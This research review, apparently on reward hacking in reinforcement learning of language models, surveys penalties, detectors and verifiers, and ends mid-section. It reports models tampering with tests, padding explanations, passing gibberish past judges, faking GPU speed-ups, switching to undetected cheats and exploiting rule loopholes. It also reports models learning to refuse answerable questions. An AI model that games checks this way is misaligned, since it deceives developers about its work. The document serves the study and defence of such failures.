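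The benefit carried over to ordinary programming tasks, where cheating meant writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. A monitor estimated the share of solutions passing those tests that had cheated. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 14% to 3% on harder LeetCode problems. These rates are approximate because the monitor agreed with human reviewers only moderately to substantially.

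Removing the cheating solutions before the imitation stage worked better than any penalty. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Instructions not to alter the test suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, but the milder wording left the true reward near 40% and the stricter wording drove it to zero.

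Filtering requires an oracle, but only once, on a fixed dataset. A penalty requires a detector on every rollout, though the detector doesn't have to know whether the answer is right. Filtering also can't remove a cheat that isn't in the data. Two of the eight models had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, with no bad examples to imitate, and a penalty would still be necessary for models like those.

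### Why the penalty also has a ceiling

Every penalty below 1 left some reason to cheat, but a very large penalty is safe only with a perfect detector. A real detector sometimes flags honest work, so a large penalty can make doing nothing earn a higher expected reward than working honestly.

Suppose that doing nothing earns 0 and never triggers a flag. Honest work beats it only if p − wf > 0, so the penalty must stay below p/f. Combining the two limits gives

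(h − p)/(d − f) < w < p/f

Such a penalty exists only if p/h > f/d, meaning that the ratio of the honest pass rate to the cheat's pass rate must exceed the ratio of the false-positive rate to the detection rate. The next table shows both limits for a cheat that always passes.

| Case | p | d | f | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.5 |
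| Easier task | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Detector misses more cheats | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Detector flags more honest work | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Harder task | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.5 |

In the last case no penalty works. A penalty above 0.5 makes honest work worse than giving up, and a penalty below 1.19 leaves cheating with a higher average reward than honest work. A gate, which sets the reward of flagged attempts to zero, doesn't help either, because cheating would earn 0.1 on average and honest work 0.045. The designer needs a better detector, easier tasks or a verifier that the cheat can't pass.

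Missed cheats and false positives raise the lower limit on the penalty equally, but only false positives reduce the upper limit. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) describes the same asymmetry in legal systems, where mistaken convictions weaken deterrence and also discourage socially useful activities. People may also take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. An agent facing a large penalty could similarly avoid legitimate methods that resemble cheating.

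Very large penalties can also remove the incentive to avoid doing further harm, a problem economists discuss under the name marginal deterrence. If kidnapping carries the maximum sentence, a kidnapper has no further legal reason to spare the victim. Polinsky and Shavell therefore favour sanctions that rise with the harm. In a composite reward, the comparable mistake is to apply one large penalty per rollout. Once an agent has tampered with one test, tampering with the other twenty adds no penalty and may raise its score.

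### How a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing

The calculation above treats the agent as if it compared average rewards. In practice, group-relative training can push an agent towards inaction even when the penalty is small. *RLVP*, which an earlier section introduced, explains why through the spread of rewards within a group. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ a score for the agent's conduct along the way, and β the weight on that score. The total reward is R = O + βΦ, and its variance within a group is

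Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every rollout fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and only the conduct score can change the policy. Li and Shi point out that this lets the agent learn from failures, but it also leads to the problem.

Four rollouts might all fail a task, with the first doing nothing, the second and third each making one forbidden move, and the fourth making two. With a penalty of 1 per move, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −2, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training reinforces doing nothing. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale. If training standardises the total reward, a small penalty therefore does little to prevent the agent from learning to do nothing on tasks it always fails.

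Li and Shi call this the inaction trap and demonstrate it with theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model under five signals, with three runs of each. One signal penalized invalid proof steps but gave no reward for finishing a proof. In all three runs with that signal, success collapsed to essentially zero, because the surest way to avoid invalid steps was to stop attempting proofs.

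Three signals without a penalty kept working in every run. Of the three runs that combined the penalty with a credit for progress, two collapsed and one reached perfect success. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the combination fails. Li and Shi report only which signals kept working, because the exact figures were noisy.

Che and colleagues found the same kind of collapse when they penalised wrong answers. Their models earned 1 for a correct answer, lost λ for a wrong one and got 0 for declining. A rational agent should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% for λ = 4.5. Instead, within ten training steps, the models were refusing questions they could still solve.

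As the model stopped answering, its average reward rose towards zero, so the training curve looked like progress. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, also failed. As the probability of answering approaches zero, each training step changes it less, which also weakens the penalty's effect. In their analysis, the collapse requires that answering every question loses points on average, and that the model's decisions about different questions share parameters, so that losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. A single run with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model did eventually escape the collapse.

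The remedy removed the option to decline during training. The model answered every question and reported its confidence, earning one reward for correctness and another for accurate confidence. After training, the developer could discard low-confidence answers. This raised accuracy and the share of questions answered.

### Four rules for using a penalty safely

From their experiments, Li and Shi draw four rules for designing penalties.

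1. Penalise a specific action that a program can recognise, such as deleting a database. A penalty for making no progress is risky, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act. In the theorem-proving experiment, the penalty without an outcome reward failed every time.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. If the agent loses points for overwriting a file it hasn't read, it should gain some for reading the file first.
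4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the correct alternative, and make the rule hard to exploit.

The fourth rule matters because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. In one test, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. The base model never read the access file, even when the prompt explained the rule. Every method that used only rewards scored zero. After the researchers added a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new instance.

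The credits in the third rule can also cause problems. In a software-repair experiment, Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter agent for running tests and making edits that a program could verify, and penalised it for repeating failed commands or editing without testing. By the end, the agent was running about 8 tests per episode in one training run and 13 in the other, and the penalised behaviours had become rarer, but it still solved essentially none of the bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the agent tested more partly because they rewarded testing directly.

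On system-administration and customer-service tasks built for the experiments, agents trained on the outcome alone broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method of penalties, credits and a few demonstrations, nearly all episodes were free of violations and task success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

On TerminalBench, a more realistic test, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. The agent didn't achieve this by doing less, since it issued about 13 productive commands per episode with the penalty and about 4 without it. Success rates were low, at 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. A more capable agent might have more to gain from a forbidden shortcut, and Li and Shi list that case as future work.

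The researchers also call the TerminalBench penalty "un-gameable", which is stronger than the evidence supports. They identified the penalised actions by hand, and they define a violation as an action that triggers the penalty. An agent that found a harmful action that the rules don't cover would therefore avoid the penalty and look better behaved in the results.

Rules can also be fully checkable and still wrong for the task. In a simulated airline customer-service task, generic rules about confirming and checking before acting led the model to stop making risky calls, and performance collapsed within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own policies, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone. They could rule out forbidden changes but couldn't be used to determine which permitted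 change the customer wanted.

### What false positives cost in practice

A model can detect gaming where nobody can write a rule, but it will sometimes flag honest work. Li and Shi trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a customer-service task that it almost always failed at first. They compared a fixed rule with a critic, a copy of the model in training that judged the model's conduct. Both set penalties in the same way. The critic caught every violation that the rule caught, and about 6% of its flags were wrong.

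| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Critic that changed along with the model | 0.94 | 0 |
| Critic frozen at the start | 0.93 | 0 |

Li and Shi attribute the critics' failure to false positives. Freezing the critic made no difference, so changes in its standards were not the cause. However, they did not vary the error rate. The rule's advantage is also less certain than the averages suggest, because its average task success of 0.33 had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

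The break-even formula doesn't explain the result either, since a detector that catches every violation and makes few mistakes should still discourage violations. The formula does predict that even rare false positives are dangerous when honest success is near zero, because the ceiling p/f is then near zero too.

On the airline task, a 4-billion-parameter model's criticism of its own work predicted failures that broke no rule much better than fixed rules did. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of warnings that were correct, was 0.63, against 0.23 for the rules. But when Li and Shi used that criticism as the training reward, the average reward fell from 0.01 to 0.00. It rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules, and from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone.

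## How can a verifier's score rise without the work being done?

Much of the cheating described so far involves an action that a rule can prohibit, such as rewriting a test file. A score can also rise because the verifier gives credit for the wrong thing. The agent breaks no rule by collecting that credit, and a detector is no more likely to flag it than honest work. In the break-even formula, d is then no larger than f, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

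The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues shows how this happens, because its oracle scored every rollout during training alongside the flawed verifier.

### An explanation task with an exact score

An access-control policy is an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks an agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the level of authentication. The first rule that matches the request determines the decision. The model receives the request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

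A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal reason if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. The oracle finds every minimal reason for a decision and then grades the features that an explanation cites:

precision = share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason

recall = share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever minimal reason gives the highest share

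exact reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) − (penalty if too long) − (penalty if it states the wrong decision)

This is a process reward, which grades the reasoning as well as the outcome, and a composite reward, which combines a score with two penalties. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites exactly those three gets a score of 1. Adding five irrelevant features leaves its recall at 1 but lowers its precision to 3/8 and its score to 0.55.

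### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven flawed verifiers, each by changing one part of the exact verifier. They audited each one on explanations with known contents. Some explanations cited a minimal reason, half of one, every feature, or only irrelevant features. Others gave only a decision or gave the wrong decision.

The audit produces two numbers, neither of which requires training a model. Selection error is how often the flawed verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half, so a coin flip scores 0.5. The average gap is the flawed verifier's score minus the exact score, on average. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, meaning it overrates explanations, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

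The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on policies it never trained on. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

| Verifier | Change from the exact verifier | Selection error | Average gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only how far the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
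| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons and checks the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads whether the text cites a feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
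| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model, not a program, decides which features the text cites | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The researchers computed the table's audit figures from the training policies after these runs had finished. An earlier audit on a single fixed policy gave selection errors similar to those in the table for both the sufficiency verifier (0.208) and the outcome-only verifier (0.504).

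### Four outcomes of training

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led to padding. Their formulas differ, but adding a feature never lowers either score, even if the feature is irrelevant, so the model learned to cite more features. The first sufficiency run produced the verifier score of 0.940 described earlier, with a true reward of only 0.667. With the recall-only verifier, the score ended at 0.974 and the true reward at 0.692.

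The outcome-only verifier gave the model little feedback. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so the rewards within a group were usually identical, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. This verifier had the highest selection error but caused less damage than padding did, because its errors rarely affected training.

Random noise weakened the training signal. The true reward still rose with 5% noise but fell with 15% or 30%. The noisy verifier's score fell further than the true reward, so it understated the trained model's performance. The optimiser also affects how much noise training can tolerate. In an earlier set-up with no limit on the size of each update, the true reward collapsed to 0.083 with 15% noise.

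The other three verifiers did little or no harm, because they rarely changed which explanation ranked highest. The outdated policy gave scores far below the true reward, but group-relative training depends mostly on the ranking. In the single run with the language-model judge, the true reward rose to 0.865, about equal to the exact verifier's average of 0.871. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit this judge, because it gave an average of 0.884 to explanations that deserved 0.731, but the audit had found few ranking errors.

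On these runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training roughly followed a simple rule:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that changed the model

where β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the rule gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured loss was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier it gives 0.07, less than half the measured 0.158. The researchers' explanation for the two values of β is that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad behaviour that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes credit that good behaviour should have earned.

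### Why the length penalty missed the padding

The model padded its explanations in both the recall-only and sufficiency runs, although the exact reward includes a penalty for long explanations. The recall-only run is the clearer test because that verifier's definition says it keeps the penalty. The sufficiency verifier's definition doesn't say this, but the penalty should have applied there too, since each flawed verifier changes only one component.

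| Training run | Features cited, early to late | Words, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Recall-only | 6.1 to 7.4 | 70 to 60 |
| Sufficiency, first run | 6.0 to 7.5 | 65 to 57 |
| Sufficiency, second run | 5.1 to 8.6 | 68 to 58 |
| Exact, first run | 5.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 54 |
| Exact, second run | 4.0 to 3.8 | 67 to 50 |

The padded explanations became shorter. A feature can be mentioned in a few words, and "the intern user with no authentication" mentions two. In the second sufficiency run, the model went from citing one feature every 13 words to citing one every 7. Explanations also became shorter under the exact verifier, where the model cited fewer features.

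A lower word limit would not have penalised irrelevant reasons, and might have encouraged an even denser list. A cap on the number of cited features would address the padding more directly, but it would also penalise honest explanations of decisions that depend on many features. To penalise the padding itself, the designer has to know which features are irrelevant and include a precision term that lowers the score when they are cited. Both verifiers lack this term, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding one to any reward of this kind.

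### What failed to replicate

The first set of runs used one model and one training program on a laptop. The researchers then rewrote the trainer for different hardware and repeated the comparison with two models and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward relative to exact training in all ten repeats, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The model also cited more features in all ten.

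The size of the loss did not replicate, averaging 0.218 in the original runs but lying between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. The researchers tested several preregistered explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for the difference. The values of β also fell, to 0.565 for optimistic verifiers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic errors still caused more loss, but the ratio of 3.2 is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

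Phi-3.5-mini, the weaker of the two models, lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency verifier. After more preparatory training it lost 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before padding does much damage. In one repeat, the loss under the outcome-only verifier was 0.094, as large as under the sufficiency verifier. The outcome-only verifier gave nearly perfect scores throughout that repeat, so a model can evidently get worse even when it gets little feedback.

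The researchers also trained models on 14 real public policies and saw no clear damage from any verifier, partly because the task was easy and even the exact verifier left the model unchanged in 85 of 150 steps. But when they tested models trained on artificial policies against five of the real ones, the padding carried over. The model that padded had the highest average F1 score of the six, at 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. Some of these policies have only three features, so citing nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly, and on such small tasks even an average computed by an oracle can hide padding.

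### Rubrics and the models that apply them

In most tasks, a program cannot list every valid reason. For open questions in medicine or science, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have a language model decide which criteria a response meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong verifier for such rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to grade its responses against the rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses but was not used in training.

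Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. They measured how much of that new credit all three panel members rejected. This is a cautious estimate, because a credit stood if even one member accepted it.

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
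| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A verifier's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria at the start, but by the end of training nearly two-thirds of the new medical credit was wrong. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it favors responses that the verifier wrongly credits. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

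In 36% of its 53,447 errors, the verifier passed a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35% it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the one the criterion named. The strong verifier made about one-seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. An anti-gaming rule would not normally forbid any of these responses.

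An external medical test supports the panel's verdict. With the weak verifier, the model's test score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still improving at the end of training. The weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it didn't show the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. This measure followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak in every run.

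### When the rubric itself is the problem

The strong verifier gave fairly little undeserved credit, but the medical model trained with it still got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the rubric to a panel of three models, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

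Verifier errors and poor rubrics therefore need different fixes. If the verifier gives credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet, a better verifier can withhold that credit. But if the response meets the criteria and is still worse, a better verifier will still give it a high score.

Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale. It rated them 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

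The rubrics rewarded this kind of writing. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

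A penalty might reduce this failure of the score. The reward formula allows criteria with negative weight, but the datasets contained none. The researchers suggest adding some as one next step, but have not shown that it would work. Their evidence for the cause is a correlation, each condition had one training run, and the panel consists of models that may share blind spots with the verifiers.

### Judges that accept gibberish

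A verifier can also fail on responses that no person would mistake for good work. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers for mathematics. When rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. With an off-the-shelf model, the trained system's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

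They then trained the small model to verify answers. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it did worse when used in reinforcement learning. After about 450 steps, the reward it gave shot up while GPT-4o's score for the same answers fell. The model producing the answers had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct. Even at its best checkpoint, the answering model's accuracy was only 55.6%.

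The off-the-shelf model was also vulnerable. In direct tests, meaningless symbols fooled it 24% of the time, although the system in training never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that the system was too weak to find it. If so, a verifier that one model did not exploit during training may still fail with a more capable model.

Both of these verifiers write out reasoning before their verdict, which gives a misleading answer more chance to influence them. A verifier that outputs only a verdict was much harder to fool, accepting symbols 0.2% of the time. In a training run that used it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout.

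A similar failure occurred in a verifier that uses a language model for only some of its checks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for items such as an email's identifier, and uses a language model to judge whether free text is equivalent.

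In search tasks, the only such action is the final message to the user, so the result depends heavily on that model's judgement. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent on the verifier's score, the agent began filling its message with increasingly complex text that resembled program code and contained no information for the user, and the judge passed it. The researchers then added a check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

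The benchmark's verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a language model judging everything at once. Those attempts came from running existing models on the benchmark, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the verifier would be on attempts by an agent trained to raise the verifier's score.

### Speed as the score

Agents that rewrite programs to run faster on graphics processors are often trained and tested on KernelBench, a set of 250 such tasks. The measured speedup is a valid score only if the timer captures all the work and the new program computes the same thing as the old one. Agents have raised their scores by violating each condition.

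*CUDA-L1* used the ratio of old to new running time as its reward. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) gamed the timing by doing work where the timer didn't measure it. The apparent overall speed-up was about 18-fold. Outside users discovered that other programs postponed the computation until after the timer had stopped. Some programs made the problem smaller, and some returned stored results, which occasionally passed because the correctness check allows small numerical differences.

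The team mostly fixed the measurement itself. The timer now waits for all work to finish, and a program must return a fully computed result before it stops. The team checks correctness on 1,000 random inputs because it considered the usual five too few. If a speed-up is greater than threefold or more than twice the previous best, the program has to repeat it on another processor. Repeating the run catches speed-ups that were due to chance, but a program that exploits a flaw in the timer will do so on the second processor too.

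The team also capped standardised rewards at 1.5 to limit how much any one result could influence training. In a group of eight where seven programs earn the same reward and one has a huge measured speed-up, the cap lowers that program's standardised reward from 2.65 to 1.5. The program still has the highest reward in its group, whether or not the speed-up is real, so the model can still learn to cheat, but more slowly.

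After the corrections, the average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold. The largest was still 120-fold, and a few such results account for much of the average. *CUDA Agent* also faults the earlier system for training and testing on the same 250 tasks.

Models may also game the verifier when a task is too hard for them. In early experiments for *Kevin*, a small model often copied the reference program instead of writing a new one. The researchers explain that when a model can't produce a working program, the copies may be the only attempts that receive any reward, so group-relative training reinforces them strongly. They switched to a more capable model, which still found ways to avoid the hardest part of the work.

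The milestone rewards in *CUDA Agent* limit how much a false timing can earn. A correct program gets 1, or 2 if it cuts the running time of the standard version by more than 5%, or 3 if it also beats an automatically optimised version by that margin. A false hundredfold speed-up earns no more than a real 6% cut in running time against both versions. But an agent that can't pass a 5% threshold honestly can still raise its reward by faking the timing.

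The system also locks the testing scripts, blocks calls to the existing library, gives the agent no web access and takes repeated, synchronised timings. But it checks each program on only five random inputs, as KernelBench does, so a program that is wrong on unusual inputs could pass.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, has since also published *KernelBench v0.1*, which lists common forms of reward hacking and gives guidance on judging whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. New cases continue to appear. *Case Study* (2026), by Wafer, a company that evaluates such agents, describes a program with an apparent 104-fold speed-up that was reading meaningless data from memory. The program passed every check until Wafer added one for whether its results were deterministic.

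## Why does penalising known cheats lead to cheats the detector misses?

A penalty lowers the reward only for attempts that the detector flags. If an agent has two ways to cheat and the detector recognises one of them, the penalty makes that one no longer worthwhile, but the other gets the same reward as before. Training then favours whichever remaining behaviour gets the most reward, which may be honest work or the cheat the detector misses.

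### A two-cheat example

The break-even penalty treats cheating as a single behaviour with a single detection rate. Suppose instead that an agent has two cheats. Cheat A always passes the verifier, and the detector always flags it. Cheat B passes 90% of the time, and the detector never flags it. Honest work passes 35% of the time, and the detector mistakenly flags it 5% of the time. At first, 95% of the agent's cheating uses cheat A, so the detector catches 95% of cheating.

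With those averages, the break-even formula gives a penalty of about 0.72. The table shows what each behaviour earns on average at several penalties.

| Penalty | Cheat A | Cheat B | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −4 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

B earns the most reward under any penalty above 0.1, and honest work never earns the most, whatever the penalty. Larger penalties widen B's lead over honest work, because honest work loses more reward whenever the detector mistakenly flags it. Once the agent has switched to B, the unchanged detector catches none of its cheating, because the 95% figure depended on which cheat the agent used.

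A sufficient penalty has to outweigh every profitable cheat separately:

w > (hᵢ − p)/(dᵢ − f) for every cheat i

Here hᵢ is how often cheat i passes and dᵢ is how often the detector flags it. The cheat with the largest value determines how large the penalty must be. If the detector flagged B 10% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 11, but with any penalty above 7, honest work earns less than doing nothing. A workable penalty exists only if the detector flags B more than about 13% of the time.

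If the detector instead missed 5% of cheats at random, every cheat would have a 95% detection rate, and a penalty slightly above 0.72 would deter both cheats. Before training, this detector would have the same average accuracy as the original.

Group-relative training can speed up the switch from A to B. In a group of eight attempts with six successful A cheats, one successful B cheat and one failure, B's advantage is +0.38 without a penalty. With a penalty of 1 on A, the A cheats get the same reward as the failure, and B's advantage rises to +2.65 because it is the only attempt still rewarded. An honest success in B's place would get the same boost, so the outcome also depends on how often the agent tries B and how often it tries to solve the task honestly.

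### How unevenly detectors work

Substituting one cheat for another matters most when a detector is much better at catching some cheats than others. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested language models as detectors on 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained a cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.45 when it judged one session at a time and 0.63 when it could compare ten.

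Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well models identified the kind of cheat once they had detected one. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical cheats, such as altering tests, and from 0 to 0.4 for cheats that depend on context, such as using leaked information. These scores don't measure detection itself, so they can't serve as values of d, but they suggest that a detector's average can hide large differences between kinds of cheat.

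*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of agents cheating on command-line tasks, shows smaller differences. GPT-5.4 judged the full records with an AUC of 0.97, meaning it rated a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest attempt 97% of the time. When the researchers removed open mentions of cheating from the agents' reasoning, detection fell most for cheats that resembled legitimate work, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. However, these agents had not trained against the judge, so they had not learned to favour the cheats it missed.

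### What happens when training includes a penalty

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors with a deliberate blind spot. In its simplest example, a model with 135 million parameters answers questions about everyday objects and earns 1 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of four words: "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The detector flags all of these except "indeed". The last column of the table applies the study's penalty of 10 for this task.

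| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged? | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to use both "actually" and "indeed". With the penalty, it consistently used "indeed".

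The same thing happened with a more capable model, Qwen3-8B, in the Countdown-Code arithmetic environment. Khalifa and colleagues had tested penalties there with a detector that caught every cheat, but Ward and colleagues used one that caught only one of three kinds. It flagged any attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed attempts that removed the rule about using each number once or substituted an easier problem.

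Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts and removed the rule on 1.6%. After training without a penalty, it replaced the test on most attempts. After training with a penalty, it no longer replaced the test, but it removed the rule on about 26% of attempts. The result was similar at every penalty size tested.

To a developer with only this detector, the model would have appeared not to cheat. Ward and colleagues simulated the developer's choice by ranking the trained models on proxy reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating. Among the models trained without the researchers' own remedy, the top-ranked one had been trained with the penalty. It cheated on 28% of attempts, and the proxy reward counted its undetected cheats as successes.

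*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger penalties did little. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose strategies in simulations of real rule systems, such as airline fares and drug patents. They had removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes in these systems. The scoring included penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and the researchers multiplied these penalties by factors from 0 to 20 across 32 simulations. Larger factors delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found roughly the same share of known loopholes during training.

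That measure counts a loophole even if the model used it only once, so a penalty could have made the model exploit loopholes less often without changing the result. The penalties also applied to consequences of being caught, which a model avoids if it finds a good loophole.

Liu and colleagues also tested specific prohibitions. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and any later attempt that broke the rule earned zero. After 100 rounds in each of five simulations, the model had found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes. Some later strategies kept the original exploit but followed the wording of the new rules more closely. The rules made exploitation harder, since most of the best scores came early and four of the five simulations had no passing attempts in the final round. But most simulations needed dozens of rules, and each rule depended on a person or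 program noticing the previous loophole.

### Using the detector without changing the reward

Ward and colleagues propose a remedy called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It uses the detector's flags to decide which parameters training on an attempt may change, and it does not change the reward.

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to every layer. The "retain" adapter is for wanted behaviour and the "forget" adapter is for cheating. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count.
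2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both adapters switched on, and score each attempt with the ordinary reward.
3. If the detector flags an attempt, update only the forget adapter, at double strength. If it doesn't, update both adapters.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain adapter switched on, in a separate "anchor" environment that offers no opportunity to cheat.
5. When training ends, delete the forget adapter and deploy the rest.

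The doubling pushes the model towards flagged behaviour as strongly as if both adapters learned from it. Without it, the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the detector would in effect be changing the reward. The researchers also adjusted the optimiser, because its normal rescaling of updates would have cancelled the doubling.

Group-relative training needs another change. The advantage becomes

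advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts) / (standard deviation of all attempts)

Flagged attempts tend to have high rewards. If the average reward included them, most unflagged attempts would fall below it, and the retain adapter would learn mainly from negative advantages.

In GRAFT, a flag doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent gains nothing by searching for the detector's blind spots. "Actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both earn 1.1, so training doesn't favour the unflagged word. The agent still learns to cheat during training, and the method depends on the cheating being in the part that the developer deletes.

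### Why undetected cheats might end up in the deleted part

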